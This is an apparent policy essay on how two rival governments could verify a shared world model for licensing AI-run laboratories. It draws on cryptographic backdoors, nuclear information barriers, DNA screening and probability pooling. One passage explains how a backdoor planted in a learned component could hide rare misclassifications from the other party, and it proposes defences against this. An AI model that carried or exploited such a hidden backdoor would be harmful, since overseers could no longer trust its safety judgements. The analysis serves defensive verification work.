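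### How an intruder changed Juniper's lock

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, put Dual_EC_DRBG into its NetScreen devices in 2008. These devices encrypt traffic between private networks. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's, but has never shown how it generated that value.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened next from old versions of the software. In 2012 an attacker they could not identify got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. Anyone who knew the d for the new point could decrypt much of the traffic. Juniper distributed the altered software until December 2015, when it first repaired the software by restoring the old Q.

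The company had tried to protect itself by passing the output through another generator, but a programming error kept that generator from running in the normal configuration, and the laboratory that certified the product missed the error. The 2008 release had also lengthened the random values that the devices sent openly, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an attacker more than the roughly 26 bytes the attack needs. To users, the output looked as random after the attacker's change as before it, so testing it would not have exposed the new point.

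The intruder had to change only a few constants because Juniper had already built the rest of the mechanism. A government that plants a back door may likewise be unable to keep it to itself. If A hid a weakness in the outbreak model it shared with B, an intruder could find the weakness or replace it with another, and use it against A's own laboratories.

### When a secret change made a cipher stronger

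An intelligence agency's unexplained change can also improve a standard. In the 1970s the NSA advised on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed at IBM. The final design contained unexplained tables of numbers, called S-boxes, and many cryptographers suspected that they hid a deliberate weakness.

Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general attack on ciphers. DES resisted it remarkably well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, revealed that his team had known of the attack since 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. They had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed the attack. Felten credits the NSA with suggesting improvements to the S-boxes, though it is less clear how the work was divided between the NSA and IBM.

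The NSA also argued for a shorter key than the 64 bits IBM had proposed. The standard used 56 bits, which made trying every key 256 times easier. Felten knew of no technical reason for this, since the longer key would have been just as fast. DES was therefore stronger against an attack that few people knew but weaker against trying every key, which a rich government could afford to do. Outsiders could see the short key and argue about it, but they could not judge the S-boxes for well over a decade, and their suspicion of those tables turned out to be misplaced.

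The NSA was much less trusted after 2013. That year it published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices such as sensors, and proposed them to ISO. Experts from friendly countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, opposed them and wanted a fuller explanation of the design. Some cited the Snowden documents. In 2018 ISO refused to add the ciphers to its standard for small devices, although nobody had published a practical attack on the full versions. Another ISO committee accepted them for radio tags later that year. A rival government would probably ask for even more explanation than these allies did.

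### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to choose constants by a public procedure. Felten suggested that NIST could have held a public "ceremony" to generate new points. A and B could do this without trusting a third party. Each would pick a secret number and publish a digital fingerprint of it, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both would then reveal their numbers and use them to compute the constants by an agreed method. One side could still influence the result by refusing to reveal its number after seeing the other's, so they should agree on a penalty for that.

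Publishing the method for generating curves does not rule out manipulation if one side chooses the starting values. The NSA provided the values behind NIST's 15 recommended elliptic curves for digital signatures. NIST later confirmed that the values for the pseudorandom curves do generate those curves, but it could not say how many values the NSA had tried. If the agency knew of a weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve after about a million attempts. There is no evidence that it did, and public researchers know of no class of weak curves large enough to make such a search practical.

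The recipe also leaves room for manipulation. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) analyse how an attacker could choose a vulnerable curve that still meets the public's criteria. Designers often take constants from the digits of a number such as π to show that they have nothing to hide. But they could have used another famous number, another way of writing it down or another scrambling function. Six such decisions with ten reasonable options each allow a million innocent-looking recipes. A and B should therefore agree on the recipe before either can calculate the result.

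Requiring written reasons for each parameter would have exposed the problem with Q early. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) quotes NIST's eventual concession that the origin of the points was "not described". A useful reason lets someone else reproduce the number, which "We generated it securely" does not. A plausible technical reason, like the one for the 2007 revision, may not be the real one. The rule's drawback is that it would have excluded the S-boxes of DES while the attack they were designed to resist was secret. Rivals should probably accept that limitation and use a slightly worse number that both can derive.

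Open competitions attract experts who want to find faults in each other's designs. NIST chose the successor to DES this way, and its reviewers recommended using competitions where appropriate. But public criticism works only if someone acts on it, and products kept Dual_EC_DRBG for years after the end of 2007, when most cryptographers outside government already considered it dead. A competition for a world model would also need data and specialists that the two governments may control, and the winner could still contain a weakness that the judges' tests miss.

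Independent implementations, which separate teams write from the same standard, are good at finding programming errors, but they would have reproduced the NSA's points. Formal proof has the same limit. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) proves that a program for one of NIST's other generators follows its specification. A similar proof for Dual_EC_DRBG would confirm that the program multiplies by the P and Q given in the standard, but the back door would remain.

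A safer design makes the secret useless to whoever has it. Felten proposed scrambling the output with a function that nobody can reverse, so that even someone who knew d could not recover the state. *Applications of Certified Randomness* describes a more general version, an "immunizer", meant to keep a generator secure even against someone who can use its back door. Juniper's failed safeguard shows that someone must also check that the protection is running.

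NIST also changed its own procedures. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, says NIST would name NSA co-authors as authors, answer all formal comments in public and require public review of NSA's designs. He thought these rules might help but were mostly not enough, and that NIST also needed more in-house expertise and a different culture. A and B would likewise each need people who can understand the whole model without the other's help.

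### Hidden choices in a world model

Most of the numbers in a world model differ from Q in one important way, which is that they are supposed to be true. A and B could not draw the chance that a dangerous DNA order leads to an outbreak from a public lottery. They could use one for arbitrary choices, such as which orders to use as tests or which random numbers to start a simulation with. For everything else, they would need to know how a hidden choice could get in:

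| Part of the agreement | Could it hide a choice? | What the other government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | No, though it may be unfair | Bargain over it |
| Established physical constants | Hardly | Measure them or look them up |
| Hand-written rules | Mainly by leaving something out | Read them and try unusual cases |
| Fitted parameters | Yes, through the choice of data or method | Repeat the calculation from the raw records |
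| Learned components | Yes | Retrain them or limit their influence |
| Training data | Yes, through what the collector included | Collect some of it independently |
| Proof certificate | No, but its premises can | Check it with its own program |

A fitted parameter is a number that analysts adjust until the model matches data. A could run ten series of trials on how easily people grow a microbe, submit the three with the lowest success rates and show its calculation in full. B would get the same answer from those records. Registering every trial beforehand would make such selection much harder. B could also run some trials itself, whereas nobody could have checked Q by measuring anything. Many fitted parameters are therefore easier to defend than cryptographic constants.

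Learned components are the closest match to Dual_EC_DRBG because research has shown that learned models can carry back doors that are very hard to detect. The danger extends to any safety specification that uses neural networks to represent human concepts such as harm, because an author could influence what counts as a violation as well as how likely it is.

Suppose A trains the component of the model that scores how dangerous a DNA sequence is. The component wrongly scores one sequence in a million as harmless, and A knows which ones. If B tests 10,000 random sequences, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one of them. B could find out whether A altered the component after training by retraining it from the same data with a jointly drawn starting value, but this would not reveal a problem that A had put into the data.

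A better protection is to limit what the learned component can decide. A and B could let it raise the estimated danger of an order but never lower the estimate that readable rules produce. Hidden errors could then cause false alarms and lose the laboratory some business, but they could not clear an order that the rules would have stopped. The laboratory would also have to refuse some harmless orders that a trustworthy component could have cleared. If the governments need the component to clear orders, each could train its own and require both to agree. A back door in one would then not be enough to clear a dangerous order, provided the two did not share data or an AI developer.

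A and B would also have to protect the model after approving it. Juniper's customers could not have found the new Q by comparing their software with the official release, because the attacker had inserted it before Juniper released the software. A and B should each keep a separate copy of the approved model, data and checker, and compare the copies before every licensing decision. An intruder would then have to make the same change in both countries to avoid detection.

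## Modelling biological and cyber hazards when the knowledge is secret

Even if governments A and B removed every hidden choice from their outbreak model, it would still lack facts it needs, because each government keeps some of them secret. The chance that a dangerous DNA order leads to an outbreak depends on who might misuse it, how soon doctors would notice the first cases and how much vaccine is stockpiled. The damage from a cyberattack depends on unrepaired software flaws and poorly defended networks. A government that shared all this would show its rival, and anyone who stole the information, where it is vulnerable.

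Leaving secrets out of the model makes the probability bound unreliable. Suppose A has secretly concluded that its health service would miss most outbreaks for weeks, which raises the chance that a dangerous order leads to an outbreak from 2 in 1,000 to 2 in 100. With A's public figure, the laboratory's risk is 2 in 100,000 a year, well within the limit of 1 in 10,000. With the secret figure, it is twice the limit. The proof certificate for the public model would still be valid, but A's officials would know that the laboratory was too dangerous. A secret could also lower the risk, as a hidden vaccine stockpile would, and B cannot tell which kind A is keeping.

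### Where rivals can cooperate on AI safety

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of joint research. Such research might make AI more capable everywhere, since some safety methods also improve performance. It might also help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door in shared software.

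They then compare four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main risks | What reduces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware or security; a partner plants a back door | Checking only agreed claims; developing the tools openly, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state steers the standard to its own advantage | Writing down only what both sides already know |
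| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Misuse, sabotage, leaks about national systems | Shared access, which makes misuse easier to notice |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Sharing secret knowledge, or ways to bring out a model's full ability | Testing for less sensitive faults, such as biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification checks a claim that somebody has already made, so it need not uncover anything new. The parties can also restrict what inspectors see, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of the cameras on inspection flights. Protocols mostly record existing knowledge, and people can write them without access to anyone's AI.

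The United States has shared safety technology on these terms before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

This ranking is based only on risk. Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate the benefits of each area or rule out cooperation on the harder ones. The ranking also gives A and B little reassurance, since the easier areas are easier largely because they avoid secret knowledge. Their examples of projects that expose secrets include a model of the danger AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure, which is the kind of world model a cyber guarantee would need. A and B could safely work together on the checker, the modelling language and the rules for reporting incidents, but they would need another method for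 the secret inputs.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side could read its own instruments, but an inspector who took full measurements of a warhead would learn how to build one. An information barrier avoids this by taking the measurements inside a sealed system and showing only whether the object passes.

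The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed this method in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that reveal its composition and mass. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists three attributes that inspectors would check: the presence of plutonium, its mix of isotopes and its mass. The computer compares each with a threshold, and a red or green light shows the result.

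Both sides have to trust the device, for different reasons. The host must certify that it leaks no secrets, and the inspectors must authenticate it, which means satisfying themselves that the lights reflect what is in the container. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, describes how far successive versions got:

- In 1999 American scientists demonstrated a system that checked the three attributes at Los Alamos. Nobody had certified or authenticated it.
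- In 2000 they showed a Russian delegation a system that checked six attributes of a real American weapon component in about an hour. If anyone opened the enclosure, the power went off and the memory erased itself. The United States had certified it for use at the site and documented it as if Russia were going to authenticate it.
- In 2009 Russian scientists demonstrated a jointly designed system that they had built at Sarov. It had certification for the Russian site and features to help with authentication.

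An American team also tried ordinary commercial parts, reasoning that neither government could easily tamper with products that a third party made and a buyer picked at random. This made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, because commercial software does many things that an inspection does not need. A and B would face the same trade-off if they ran their outbreak model on standard computers.

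The Trilateral Initiative failed for political reasons more than technical ones. Shea's 2001 *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* noted that the parties had made no legal commitment, and the work ended the following year. *Verification Is Possible* attributes the ending to political change in Washington and Moscow rather than to serious objections to the method. The governments never used the method to verify a treaty.

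Britain and Norway made a new attempt in 2007. Norway had no nuclear weapons and could not lawfully learn how to make them. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they built a battery-powered device that checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. They wrote its software in both a high-level and a low-level language to find out which version was easier to authenticate. They tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and again in 2014 after improving its accuracy. It remained a research tool because it had worked only in controlled conditions, and they still did not know how to interpret its results for an unknown object at a working site.

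Britain and Norway had more trouble in a 2010 exercise, when Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not say how the storage containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would hold, whether somebody could divert material or whether the hosts could fool the detector. The inspectors also misunderstood what the building was for because of ambiguous terms. Both teams wanted the exercise to succeed, so rival governments would probably do worse.

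The hardest part for A and B would be what nuclear inspectors call the initialisation problem, which is how to know, before any measurement, that the object entering the system is the one the host says it is. Inspectors can at least detect the radiation that plutonium emits, but a file has no such physical signature. A sealed computer could confirm that a file from A implies a chance of an outbreak below 1 in 100, but not that the file was A's real assessment.

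### DNA screening with a hidden hazard list

DNA makers want to refuse orders for dangerous sequences, but a full list of those sequences could help an attacker, and customers do not want outsiders to read their orders. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a group of biologists and cryptographers launched in 2022, protects both the list and the orders.

The system lets the two sides compare their data in scrambled form. The DNA maker's computer turns each short piece of an order into a number h using a public method. It picks a random number r and sends hʳ to a set of computers called keyservers, which jointly hold a secret key k and return hʳᵏ. The DNA maker's computer removes r, which leaves hᵏ, and sends this to a database of hazards scrambled with the same key. If hᵏ matches an entry, the order contains a listed hazard. This process hides h from the keyservers and the hazard list from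 the DNA maker. As with the elliptic curve in Dual_EC_DRBG, nobody has a practical way to recover the key from the result.

Each answer still reveals a little about the list, so someone could rebuild part of it by submitting many sequences and noting which ones match. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes statistical checks for this kind of attack. It also describes exemption tokens, which let a laboratory order specific hazards that its biosafety authority has approved.

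Independent researchers found weaknesses in the system's communications. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) reports that the keyservers and the database cannot reliably verify who is contacting them. An attacker who can pose as someone else is harder to stop from guessing what is on the list. The researchers also showed that, under certain conditions, an attacker could swap one response for another without detection. They found both faults by analysing formal models of the protocol, so proofs can help here even when the data stay secret.

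A and B could each supply a scrambled list of hazardous sequences and block any order that matched either list. Neither would have to tell the other which pathogens worried it. But B could also list harmless sequences that A's laboratory sells, and A would see only that it was losing orders, so they would need a neutral panel with security clearance to hear appeals. The lists would also cover only recognised hazards, and a match would not supply the probability that the outbreak model needs.

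Proposals for tiered access to biological data would apply a similar idea to AI training. Most data would stay open, but only vetted researchers could use the small part most likely to help a model design a dangerous pathogen. The developers of Evo 2, a biological AI model released in 2025, went further and left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. An outbreak model built with the same omissions would be safer to share but worse at predicting the outbreaks that A and B care about. Under a tiered scheme, A and B would also have to agree on who vets the researchers, and each would suspect the other's candidates.

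### The failure of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. The protocol also provided for investigations of suspected violations.

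In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no changes to it would be enough. American officials argued that it would endanger biodefence secrets and the trade secrets of drug companies, and that it would not catch a determined cheat. These objections are connected because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. An inspection limited enough to protect secrets is unlikely to prove much, while a thorough one could expose a country's defences.

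Secrecy was one of several obstacles. Russia wanted precise definitions and thresholds, and several developing countries wanted an end to export controls on biological equipment. But the United States did have secret biodefence projects, which newspapers revealed in September 2001, and critics considered some of them close to the convention's limits. Even a government that believed it was complying could therefore have found a full declaration embarrassing.

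No information barrier could have saved the protocol, because the negotiators had no measurement equivalent to the plutonium ratio. A weapons programme differs from a defensive one mainly in its purpose, which no instrument measures. A and B would avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the probability of an outbreak from a laboratory, whatever its purpose, but they would still need to know what goes on inside.

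### Software flaws and lists that age

Governments also keep secret some flaws in software that their own citizens use. When an American agency finds a flaw, officials from several departments weigh how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it would be for spying. They then either tell the manufacturer, which can fix it, or keep it secret and review the decision each year. Britain has a similar process. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days of learning of them.

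Keeping a software flaw secret can backfire. In 2017 a group published attack tools stolen from the NSA. A month earlier Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw, but many organisations had not installed it, and the WannaCry worm then used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A world model would therefore have to include which flaws exist and who has patched them.

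A model that listed individual flaws would be dangerous to share and would soon be out of date. Manufacturers repair old flaws and add new ones with almost every release, and AI is speeding up the search for them. An American official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner had gone further and said it "broke into" almost all the classified systems. Even on the official's more cautious account, a list that A gave B could be incomplete the same day.

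A and B could model rates instead. If conditions are steady,

open flaws = flaws found per month × months needed to repair each

If 50 flaws are found each month and each takes two months to repair, about 100 are open at any time, regardless of which flaws they are. If AI multiplies the discoveries by ten and repair times stay the same, the number rises to 1,000. From these averages, a rival could learn how slowly A repairs its systems, but not where to attack. The averages would be less precise than a list of flaws, because one flaw in a power grid may matter more than hundreds elsewhere, and they would need frequent updates.

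### Classified tests of AI models

The NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, has used secret knowledge to test a private company's AI. In April 2024, it began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

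The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level Anthropic could access. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran it on hundreds of artificial prompts and sent the results back for the agency to check.

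Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and flagging none of 80 is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4 per cent. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A later step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

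This is good evidence that a government can turn secret knowledge into a tool that outsiders can use. But Anthropic had to trust the agency not to leave anything important off the list, and it had reason to, since both wanted the same result. B would have less reason to trust a list from A.

Even this partnership came under strain. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic's technology after President Trump ordered agencies to stop working with the company. By September, the department's top IT official was saying that "everybody wants" Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, but that does not show whether the nuclear tests continued.

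The American government has since made its testing more secret. An executive order of June 2026 called for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told the government's civilian testing centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the standards for the new voluntary tests were still confidential.

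Close allies have also lost access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. If the US government hesitates to share models with Britain, it is unlikely to share the classified tests with China.

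### Three ways to handle secret inputs

A and B could write a public model that assumes the worst wherever the facts are secret. For the DNA laboratory, it could assume that every dangerous order the AI approves leads to an outbreak. No secret about vaccines or hospitals could then make the true risk higher than the modelled risk. But the modelled risk for the laboratory would be 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the limit, and the AI would have to cut its chance of approving a dangerous order to 1 in 10,000. To do this, it would probably refuse many harmless orders, and most of the harm from those refusals would fall on A.

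The method is less useful for cyberattacks. If the governments assume that an attacker can break into any software, no connected system will meet the safety specification. Milder assumptions could reveal secrets. If B suddenly insisted on assuming that power stations take a month to install software fixes, A might guess that B knows of a flaw in the stations' software.

Sealed modules would preserve more of the detail. Each government would put its secret data into a program that answers agreed queries from the joint model and reveals nothing else. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, so that countries could test each other's AI models without seeing the sensitive data. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

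Neither government can audit the contents of the other's sealed module. B's module could return a high figure for every order and shut A's laboratory, and test questions would catch only crude cheating. The governments could at least record a digital fingerprint of the data beforehand, so that each could check what the other had put in when the secrets expired, perhaps after ten years. This would deter only governments that cared about being caught so much later.

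Sealed modules also leak information through their answers. Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, enough to determine most inputs quite precisely. A and B would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them.

The third option is for each government to keep its own secret model, run it on the same AI system and announce only whether the system passes. The laboratory would open if the system passed both. This is the easiest arrangement to start, and two independent models protect against a mistake in either. But neither government could check the other's proof, and either could block the laboratory without giving a reason. With their present figures, A would announce a pass and B a fail, and neither would learn how to resolve the difference.

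Even these announcements reveal something about B's secret figure. If B published its total of 3 in 10,000, A could divide it by the AI's 1 in 100 chance of approving a dangerous order and get the secret figure, 3 in 100. From a bare "fail", A learns only that the figure is above 1 in 100. But if A keeps improving the AI and resubmitting it, and it fails at 1 in 200 and passes at 1 in 300, A can work out from B's honest answers, without any spying, that the figure is between 2 and 3 in 100.

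A combination would probably work best. A and B could compare hazard lists through a sealed system like SecureDNA, which needs only to find matches, and keep their threat assessments in separate national models, with the public model as a fallback. If the laboratory failed under B's secret model, A could still open it by reducing the AI's chance of approving a dangerous order to 1 in 10,000. B could not object on secret grounds, because the risk would be within the limit even if every dangerous order the AI approved caused an outbreak. The two governments would still have to agree on which orders are dangerous and how to test for such a small chance.

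## Combining two governments' probabilities

Even after joint trials and sealed models, governments A and B could still have different figures for the DNA laboratory. A's model gives a yearly outbreak probability of 2 in 100,000, and B's gives 3 in 10,000. The agreed limit is 1 in 10,000, so the laboratory passes on A's figure and fails on B's. To reach one verdict, the governments need a rule for combining the two figures. Statisticians and philosophers have studied such rules, which they call opinion pooling, since at least the 1960s. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey of the subject, concludes that no single rule works for every occasion.

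### Three rules and two verdicts

Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If p and q are A's and B's probabilities and w is the weight on A's, between 0 and 1, then

pooled probability = w p + (1 − w) q

Equal weights give 1.6 in 10,000, and the laboratory fails. Stewart and Ojea Quintana write in *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used equal weights in a study of how often reactor accidents happen.

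Logarithmic pooling, also known as geometric pooling, averages the logarithms of the odds:

pooled odds = (odds of p)ʷ × (odds of q)¹⁻ʷ

For rare events the odds and the probability are almost the same, so with equal weights the result is close to √(pq), or about 0.8 in 10,000, and the laboratory passes.

The two averages differ because linear pooling depends mostly on the larger figure, with B's contributing 1.5 of the 1.6 in 10,000. Logarithmic pooling averages the figures by ratio, so its result is about four times A's figure and a quarter of B's. The laboratory passes under linear pooling only if A's model gets at least 71 per cent of the weight, but 41 per cent is enough under logarithmic pooling.

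The governments could also keep both models in a credal set, a set of admissible probability distributions, instead of merging the figures. They would then judge the laboratory by the highest probability in the set, which is B's 3 in 10,000, so the laboratory would fail.

### When each rule is right

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derived the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability and checked them in simulations. Averaging is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. This fits A and B fairly well if one of their two outbreak models is right. Logarithmic pooling is correct, for example, when both reports repeat the same evidence. This case does not describe A and B, whose figures differ, because two governments that read the same evidence correctly from the same starting point would report the same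 figure.

If the parties started from the same probability π and then found independent evidence, they should multiply their odds:

pooled odds = odds of p × odds of q × (1 − π)/π

Suppose both governments started at 1 in 100,000. A's evidence doubled that probability to 2 in 100,000, and B's separately multiplied it by 30, to 3 in 10,000. Together, their evidence multiplies the starting probability by 60, which gives 6 in 10,000, twice B's figure. If they had reached the same separate figures from a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, both would have found reassuring evidence, and the combined probability would be far below A's figure.

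| Rule | Yearly probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 1.6 in 10,000 | Fail |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 0.8 in 10,000 | Pass |
| Multiplied odds, both started at 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 in 10,000 | Pass |
| Multiplied odds, both started at 1 in 100,000 | 6 in 10,000 | Fail |
| Credal set, highest probability | 3 in 10,000 | Fail |

Success in ordinary forecasting is a poor guide to the right rule here. Tammet and colleagues report that researchers have improved scores in forecasting tournaments by multiplying the averaged log-odds by a factor above one, which pushes the result away from 50 per cent. For the laboratory, a factor of only 1.1 would cut the logarithmic result from 0.8 to 0.3 in 10,000 without any new evidence about outbreaks.

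If A and B want a single figure, linear pooling is the most defensible method, because they mainly disagree about which model is right. They would still have to justify equal weights. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case by the philosopher David Christensen, in which two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. If they have the same information and are equally good at arithmetic, Christensen thinks each should give both answers equal credence. A and B have different secrets and different experts, so this argument does not apply to them, although neither can easily prove that the other deserves less weight.

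Another approach is to have one person treat everybody's probabilities as evidence and form a judgement. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) notes that this "supra Bayesian" may be real or fictitious, and from inside or outside the group. Two rival governments would have trouble agreeing on a real person for this role.

The two governments therefore need to negotiate the rule. A would prefer logarithmic pooling, and B would prefer an average or the credal set. As with the model's inputs, they should settle the rule before they calculate any totals, though each may already know which one tends to favour it.

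### Properties that separate the rules

Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed the early research on pooling in 1986. Much of it is about which desirable properties a rule can have at once, and some of these properties would matter a great deal to A and B.

One desirable property of a pooling method is that it gives the same result whether governments combine their probabilities before or after learning from new evidence. Suppose A thinks it 10 per cent likely that untrained people can grow a certain pathogen, and B thinks it 50 per cent likely. A joint trial then produces a result that both consider four times as likely if untrained people can grow it than if they can't. With linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, the governments get 55 per cent if they update first and 63 per cent if they average first. A government could therefore gain by choosing when to release its evidence.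 Logarithmic pooling gives 57 per cent in either order, provided both sides agree on the factor of four.

Logarithmic pooling can, however, change the probability of an event even when both governments agree on it. Suppose both put the chance of receiving a dangerous order this year at 20 per cent. A divides this into 19 per cent for a virus and 1 per cent for a bacterium, and B does the reverse. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes (virus, bacterium or neither) gives a chance of about 10 per cent for a dangerous order, while linear pooling keeps it at 20 per cent.

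Linear pooling does not always preserve independence. Suppose A now puts the chance that the AI approves a dangerous order at 1 in 50 a year, and B puts it at 1 in 200. Each government multiplies this by its earlier figure for what happens next, which is 2 in 1,000 for A and 3 in 100 for B. The totals are 0.4 in 10,000 for A and 1.5 in 10,000 for B. Their average is 0.95 in 10,000, so the laboratory passes. If the governments average each input first and then multiply, they get 2 in 10,000, and it fails. Each government treats the two steps as independent, but the steps are linked in the average of their models, because the model with the higher chance of approval has the lower figure for what happens next.

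The governments would therefore have to agree on which step of the calculation to pool. Dietrich and List (2017) develop a premise-based approach in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, which pools the basic probabilities first and then uses them to constrain the rest. This would suit A and B if different experts supplied each input. If each model is a coherent whole, pooling the totals makes more sense.

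No formula will remove all these conflicts. Stewart and Ojea Quintana cite a theorem that applies whenever there are at least three mutually exclusive events. If a rule returns one probability for each event, uses only the parties' probabilities for that event and preserves independence, it must copy one party's probabilities. For A and B, that would mean adopting one government's model.

| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Credal set |
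|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling and updating can come in either order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on a single event survives | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Independence survives | Not in general | Not in general | Yes, if the set holds only the original models |

### How a credal set works

A credal set gives each event a range. For a set of models M and an event E,

lower probability of E = the smallest probability that any model in M gives E

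upper probability of E = the largest probability that any model in M gives E

The lower probability of an outbreak at the laboratory is 2 in 100,000 and the upper probability is 3 in 10,000. The lower probability of no outbreak is therefore 99.97 per cent, or 1 minus the upper probability of an outbreak. The range does not imply that values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends.

A safety rule can require the upper probability to be at or below the limit. A and B then have to agree on which models are admissible, but not on how credible each one is. If A improved its AI so that the chance of approving a dangerous order fell to 1 in 300 a year, the risk would be 1 in 10,000 under B's model and about 0.07 in 10,000 under A's. Any weighted average of the two would also be within the limit, so both governments could sign the licence even if each gave the other's model almost no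 weight.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend sets of probabilities with a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi. People can reach a consensus as the outcome of an inquiry or look for common ground before it starts. An average of 1.6 in 10,000 is neither kind of agreement, since no experiment supports it and neither government believes it. The set rules out only what both governments already reject, so they can investigate further without first conceding the point in dispute.

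Levi would include every weighted average of the two models, because each average is a possible resolution of the conflict. Adding them does not change the upper probability of an outbreak, which always comes from one of the original models. But it brings back averages in which independent steps become linked. For licensing the laboratory, A and B could keep only their two models.

Genest and Zidek doubted whether anyone could use such a set of probabilities "at the end of the day". A safety limit gives the set a clear use, because the verifier only has to compare its upper probability with the limit.

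In the guaranteed safe AI framework, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, a guarantee can refer to a single world model, a set of models or a distribution over models. Using a distribution amounts to linear pooling, while using a set requires the proof to hold for every model in it. In his plan for ARIA, Dalrymple wanted guarantees that covered an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, with AI systems searching for the worst case. He argued that ordinary probability was not enough because there is no natural way to assign probabilities to some sets of possibilities. The mathematics is the same when rival governments supply the models, but each government then has an interest in which models the set contains.

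### Vetoes, wide ranges and dilation

The upper probability rule lets either government block a laboratory by adding a pessimistic model. If B submitted a model in which 3 in 10 dangerous orders led to an outbreak, the AI would have to cut its chance of approving a dangerous order to 1 in 3,000. This veto is limited if both governments agree on how well the AI screens orders, because the most pessimistic model either can submit is one in which every dangerous order causes an outbreak. If B may also dispute how well the AI screens orders, B can always block the laboratory.

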